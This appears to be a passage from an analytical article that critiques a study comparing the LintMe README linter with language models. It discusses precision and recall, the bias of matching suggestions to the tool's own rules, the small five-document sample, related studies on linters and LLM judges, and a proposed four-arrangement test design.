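LintMe flagged more problems than the models on all five READMEs, including most of those the models found. GPT-5 came closest to matching it.

Mynampaty and colleagues acknowledge that many of the rules have no single ground truth, and that their own perspectives bias their belief that LintMe's answers are right. They call the test a short check and warn that better prompts may change the results. Later in the paper, they write that the comparison suggests LintMe is "more precise" than ordinary language models, but they didn't measure precision in its normal sense, the share of flags that are correct.

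### More flags are not more correct flags

Judging a list of flags takes recall, the share of real problems that it finds, as well as precision. Suppose LintMe raises 25 flags on a README and the open prompt raises 10. Here are two invented cases that fit those counts, assuming each correct flag identifies a different problem:

| | Real problems | LintMe's correct flags | Open prompt's correct flags |
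|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected page | 30 | 24 (precision 96%, recall 80%) | 9 (precision 90%, recall 30%) |
| Polished page | 12 | 10 (precision 40%, recall 83%) | 9 (precision 90%, recall 75%) |

On the neglected page, LintMe is clearly better than the prompt. On the polished page, it finds one more real problem but also raises 14 more false alarms. A reader can't use the published averages to tell these cases apart.

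Some of LintMe's flags may have been wrong. The paper's appendix lists about 50 rules. If each flag is one failed rule, as the paper suggests, these well-known projects failed about half of them. The list includes rules for a link back to the top of the page and a citation in BibTeX, a format for academic references, and not every README needs these.

LintMe also raised some doubtful flags in its developers' own user study. When one participant checked the code examples in a README, LintMe flagged Python code because the rule's default settings allowed only Bash. The participant added Python to the settings, and LintMe then flagged the indentation. After looking at an image of the finished page, the participant decided the indentation was fine and ignored the flag.

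Rule-based checkers in other fields also raise many false alarms. *InterA11y* (2026) tested tools that look for website barriers to disabled people. On average, 36.4% of the rule-based checkers' flags were wrong. All three checkers based on language models found more of the real problems than any rule-based checker did, but still only about 30–50% of them. The test used problems that depend on a page's changing context, which are hard for fixed rules to detect, so it probably understates how well rule-based checkers work elsewhere.

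A false alarm from LintMe may do little harm when there are only a handful of flags, because the user can ignore it. But one participant in the LintMe study found the number of rules overwhelming, and LintMe's developers worry that people will ignore a long list.

### LintMe's own rules as the yardstick

Matching every suggestion to a LintMe rule makes the lists comparable, but it also favours LintMe. Suppose a model makes 15 suggestions, of which 10 match a rule and 5 are good advice that no rule covers. Those 5 aren't counted, whereas everything LintMe reports matches one of its own rules by design. The paper doesn't report how many suggestions matched no rule.

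The list also has overlapping rules. Three limit sentence length, one of them meant for datasets, and two require a link to a demonstration. Separate rules require a neutral tone and objective content. LintMe might therefore flag a README with long sentences three times, while a model would probably mention the problem once. The person doing the matching then decides whether that comment counts as one flag or three.

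Other suggestions are harder to match. "Add a short example near the top" could belong under the rule for a quick-start section, the rule for complete sections or the rule for varied content. The two developers discussed the matches instead of making them independently, so we don't know how often they would have agreed. They also knew which tool was theirs, and that can influence debatable decisions even when people try to be fair.

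Some rules need information that the models didn't have. LintMe can test whether links work and compare a README with its earlier versions, but a model that receives only the text can't do either. If the model misses a broken link, that is a good reason to use a link checker, but it doesn't show how well the model judges writing.

### One broad question or many narrow ones

The comparison is only partly between rules and language models, because LintMe's rules for tone, jargon and objectivity call a language model themselves. The appendix marks 12 rules as doing so, and each is a separate pass-or-fail question. The developers acknowledge that this makes their result somewhat unsurprising.

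For tone, then, the test compares many narrow questions with one broad one. LintMe's narrow question about tone requires a verdict, but a model given the whole rule list can mention seven problems and stop, and each rule it doesn't mention counts as a pass. This might help explain why supplying the rules produced fewer flags (7.25) than leaving them out (9.6). The instruction to apply only the listed rules could also have reduced the number of flags, and the developers may have been generous in matching the open prompt's looser suggestions to rules.

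In *The More the Better?*, Liu (2026) tested the effect of splitting requirements across several calls to a model. A computer program wrote 300 credit memos, some with planted contradictions, such as two different figures for the applicant's income. The same model checked each memo against six requirements, either all in one call or in three calls of two requirements each, with the same wording. Liu knew the right answer for all 1,800 combinations of memo and requirement, of which 1,136 had no defect.

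Splitting the work helped three of the four models catch 8 to 10 percentage points more of the contradictions that came with a plausible excuse. It also led all four models to raise more false alarms. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of defects caught and the share of clean items passed, changed by no more than 2 points. The split version used more than twice as many tokens.

The fourth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did worse when each call asked a narrower question. With all six requirements in one call, it had already caught every contradiction of this kind. Splitting the requirements across calls made it miss two defects and raise 15 more false alarms. Most of the false alarms came from the call that checked whether income figures matched. There, the model objected to a sentence that added a housing allowance to the applicant's income, although a requirement in another call covered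 this. A separate check on tone could fail in the same way, for instance by flagging a blunt safety warning that another rule requires.

Liu also asked the broad question three times and kept anything flagged at least once. On the two Claude models, this gave higher balanced accuracy than splitting the requirements across narrower calls. The result is exploratory, but it suggests some of the benefit of many narrow calls may come from making more calls.

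*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three language models on nine sets of human-labelled texts, including essays and chatbot replies. Its main conclusions were the same whether a model judged one criterion at a time or read the whole rubric at once. In both versions the model had to give a verdict on every criterion, which the models in the LintMe test did not have to do. LintMe's lead over the prompt with rules might therefore shrink if that prompt required a pass or a fail for each rule.

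Both studies are good reasons not to assume that the 25.4 flags from narrow checks are all real problems, or that only a linter could find those problems. But neither study settles the question for READMEs. Whether a tone is promotional often has no definite answer, unlike the contradictions in Liu's study.

### What five READMEs can establish

LintMe flagged more problems on five READMEs out of five. A sign test asks how surprising this would be if LintMe and the models were equally likely to come out ahead on any README. The chance that LintMe would win all five is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, in which the models win all five:

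p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

This is above the usual cutoff of 0.05, but with only five documents, no result could fall below it. Six wins out of six would give a p-value of about 0.03.

The 120 reviews don't change this calculation, because repeated runs on the same page aren't separate evidence. Running a model three times on the Pandas page shows how steady its output is on that page, but not what it would output for another project's page.

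A perfect record in five attempts is also compatible with frequent failure. Suppose LintMe would flag fewer problems than the models on 45% of all READMEs. The chance of seeing no such failure in a random sample of five is

0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05

By the usual 95% standard, the five wins therefore don't rule out a failure rate of about 45%.

The sign test ignores the size of each win, and the gaps here were large. LintMe runs dozens of separate checks, so its lists are almost certainly longer in most cases. The small sample matters more for whether LintMe's flags are more useful, which the study didn't test. A test of usefulness could count a win each time independent readers prefer LintMe's list for a README.

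The number of READMEs needed depends on how often LintMe really wins. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 level, a standard approximation is

number of READMEs ≈ ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(w × (1 − w))) ÷ (w − 0.5))²

where w is the true win rate. If LintMe wins on 80% of READMEs, the tester needs about 20. If it wins on 65%, which would still be a worthwhile advantage, the tester needs about 85.

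These calculations also assume a random sample, but the developers picked five projects for variety. All five are well known, so the models may have seen these pages during training. A student's first README could give a different result.

### What the comparison does show

LintMe, an experimental tool, works on real pages with very different layouts. The developers also used the same building blocks to write 12 rules for recipes, and spot-checked each rule by hand. Even popular recipe sites broke basic style advice, such as to give the unit for a temperature.

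In the study, all the systems reliably noticed a missing table of contents or incomplete sections. But with plain prompts, none of the models flagged offensive words, non-objective language or a README outside the standard location, all of which LintMe flagged.

These omissions differ in importance. The models had only the text of the README, so they couldn't know where the file was. LintMe's flag about the location is also worth checking, because large projects normally keep their README in the standard place. Some of the words flagged as offensive may be harmless too, since one LintMe rule flags "master", which many projects have used as the name of their main branch of code.

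The missing comments about objective language are the most relevant to judging neutrality. LintMe used a language model to detect language that wasn't objective, but the models in the comparison did not flag any, even when the prompt included the rules. A model that can flag promotional language when asked directly may not do so in a general review. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged far more of the biased Wikipedia sentences when the prompt described the policy. No independent readers judged the READMEs in the comparison, so we don't know whether they were promotional.

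The models' lists also varied between repeated runs, even though the developers had set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0 where they could. The developers plotted this variation instead of choosing one run. Verdicts varied between runs in other studies too. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice on 82 items, it gave the same verdict on 71. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), a language model checked engineering requirements against several quality criteria, including whether each requirement was "singular", meaning that it stated only one thing. Depending on the run, the model missed anywhere from none to all of the faults on that criterion.

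### A code-style comparison with clearer answers

Programming also has style rules, many of which have definite answers. *Checkstyle+* (Dodor and Lopes, 2025) summarises Dodor's 2024 master's thesis, which compared linters and language models on Python and Java code. The linters were generally more accurate and reliable. The models often missed simple faults in indentation and spacing, but did better on rules that require an understanding of context or language.

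This doesn't contradict the LintMe result. Dodor's thesis compared the accuracy of linters with that of language models, whereas Mynampaty and colleagues counted flags, and LintMe contains both kinds of checker. Both studies support using code for mechanical checks, such as counting spaces, and a language model for checks that depend on the wording.

Dodor and Lopes built such a tool by adding a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to Checkstyle, a popular linter for Java. Checkstyle accepts the name "checkperfectsquare" because it begins with a lowercase letter, as the style guide requires. A reader can see that it contains three words and should be "checkPerfectSquare". The developers tested nine rules about names and comments on 380 files:

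| Tool | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkstyle | 1,052 | 2 | 384 |
| Checkstyle+ | 1,434 | 1 | 2 |

These figures are more informative than LintMe's because they include false alarms and misses. Nearly all the extra flags were correct by the developers' labels. But this is another author-run evaluation, and Dodor and Lopes chose rules on which they expected a language model to help. The model also performed much better here than in their preliminary test on ten files, where it found 67–88% of the problems, depending on the temperature setting. They don't explain the difference, so the nearly perfect score deserves some caution.

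The way Dodor and Lopes counted false alarms also matters for tone. Gemini kept adding advice that the style guide didn't require, such as suggesting a more descriptive name. They couldn't stop this completely, so they told it to label such remarks as warnings, which didn't count as false alarms. Repeated outputs were about 92% similar in wording when they included only clear violations, but 55% similar when they also included warnings. Most comments on tone resemble the warnings because they depend on the reader's judgment.

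Language models sometimes beat linters, which are rule-based checkers, at finding faults in code. *A Study of Large Language Models in Detecting Python Code Violations* (Mohammed Salih and Sarhan) tested six models and two linters on 75 short programs containing 27 types of fault. It scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.81, slightly above the linter Flake8 at 0.79. The other linter, Pylint, scored 0.35, and ChatGPT scored 0.13. Claude found missing comments and other documentation problems that neither linter caught.

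ChatGPT scored poorly in large part because the researchers gave it 25 programs at a time. When they gave it one program at a time, its score rose to 0.77, and all the other models improved too. The second test used only 15 of the programs, so the exact gain is uncertain. Still, testing only in batches would have badly underestimated ChatGPT, and the single broad prompt in the LintMe comparison may have led to a similar underestimate.

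### A better test

A better test would separate the effect of having a rule list from the effect of asking many questions. It could use the 12 LintMe rules that call a language model, with the same model throughout, and compare four arrangements:

| | One call | Twelve calls |
|---|---|---|
| No rule list | Ask for improvements once | Ask the same open question twelve times and combine the answers |
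| Rule list | Supply all twelve rules and require a verdict on each | Ask about one rule at a time |

Checks that need code, such as finding broken links, belong in a separate test because a model that sees only the text can't do them.

The tester would then plant errors in copies of the READMEs. One copy might describe the software as "the most elegant charting library ever written", and another might use an abbreviation without explaining it. Readers should first agree that each edit makes the page worse. Some of the errors should be subtle, since almost any method can catch a blatant one. Projects also keep a history of changes to their READMEs, so the tester could restore promotional phrases that maintainers had removed.

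Suppose the tester plants 40 errors, and the four arrangements find these numbers:

| | One call | Twelve calls |
|---|---|---|
| No rule list | 12 | 18 |
| Rule list | 26 | 29 |

Most of the improvement here comes from including the rules in the prompt, so a developer could get nearly all the benefit from one well-written prompt. If the single call with rules had found only 14 errors, asking about each rule separately would account for much more of the improvement, and that would support LintMe's design.

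Planted errors measure recall, but they don't show whether the other flags are right. To check those, the tester needs readers to score all the flags blind, in one format and in random order. They would mark each flag as right, wrong or open to either reading. The readers should include both newcomers and experienced users, because jargon that confuses one group may be useful to the other.

The tester could also mix in invented complaints about randomly chosen passages. If readers accept 30% of these, they are probably agreeing too readily, and a method whose flags they accept 60% of the time is less impressive than it seems.

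This would be manageable. Randomly choosing five flags per arrangement from each of 20 READMEs would give 400 flags. If three readers judged every flag, they would make 1,200 judgments, which would take about 10 hours in total at half a minute each. With 85 READMEs, it would take about 42 hours. The tester can then estimate how many correct flags each arrangement raises by multiplying its estimated precision by its total number of flags.

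Before running the test, the tester should decide how many more false alarms they would accept to find one more real problem. On the polished page in the earlier example, LintMe found one more problem than the open prompt but raised 14 more false alarms. A hospital might accept that for a leaflet about when to stop eating before surgery, but a volunteer who maintains a small software project probably wouldn't.
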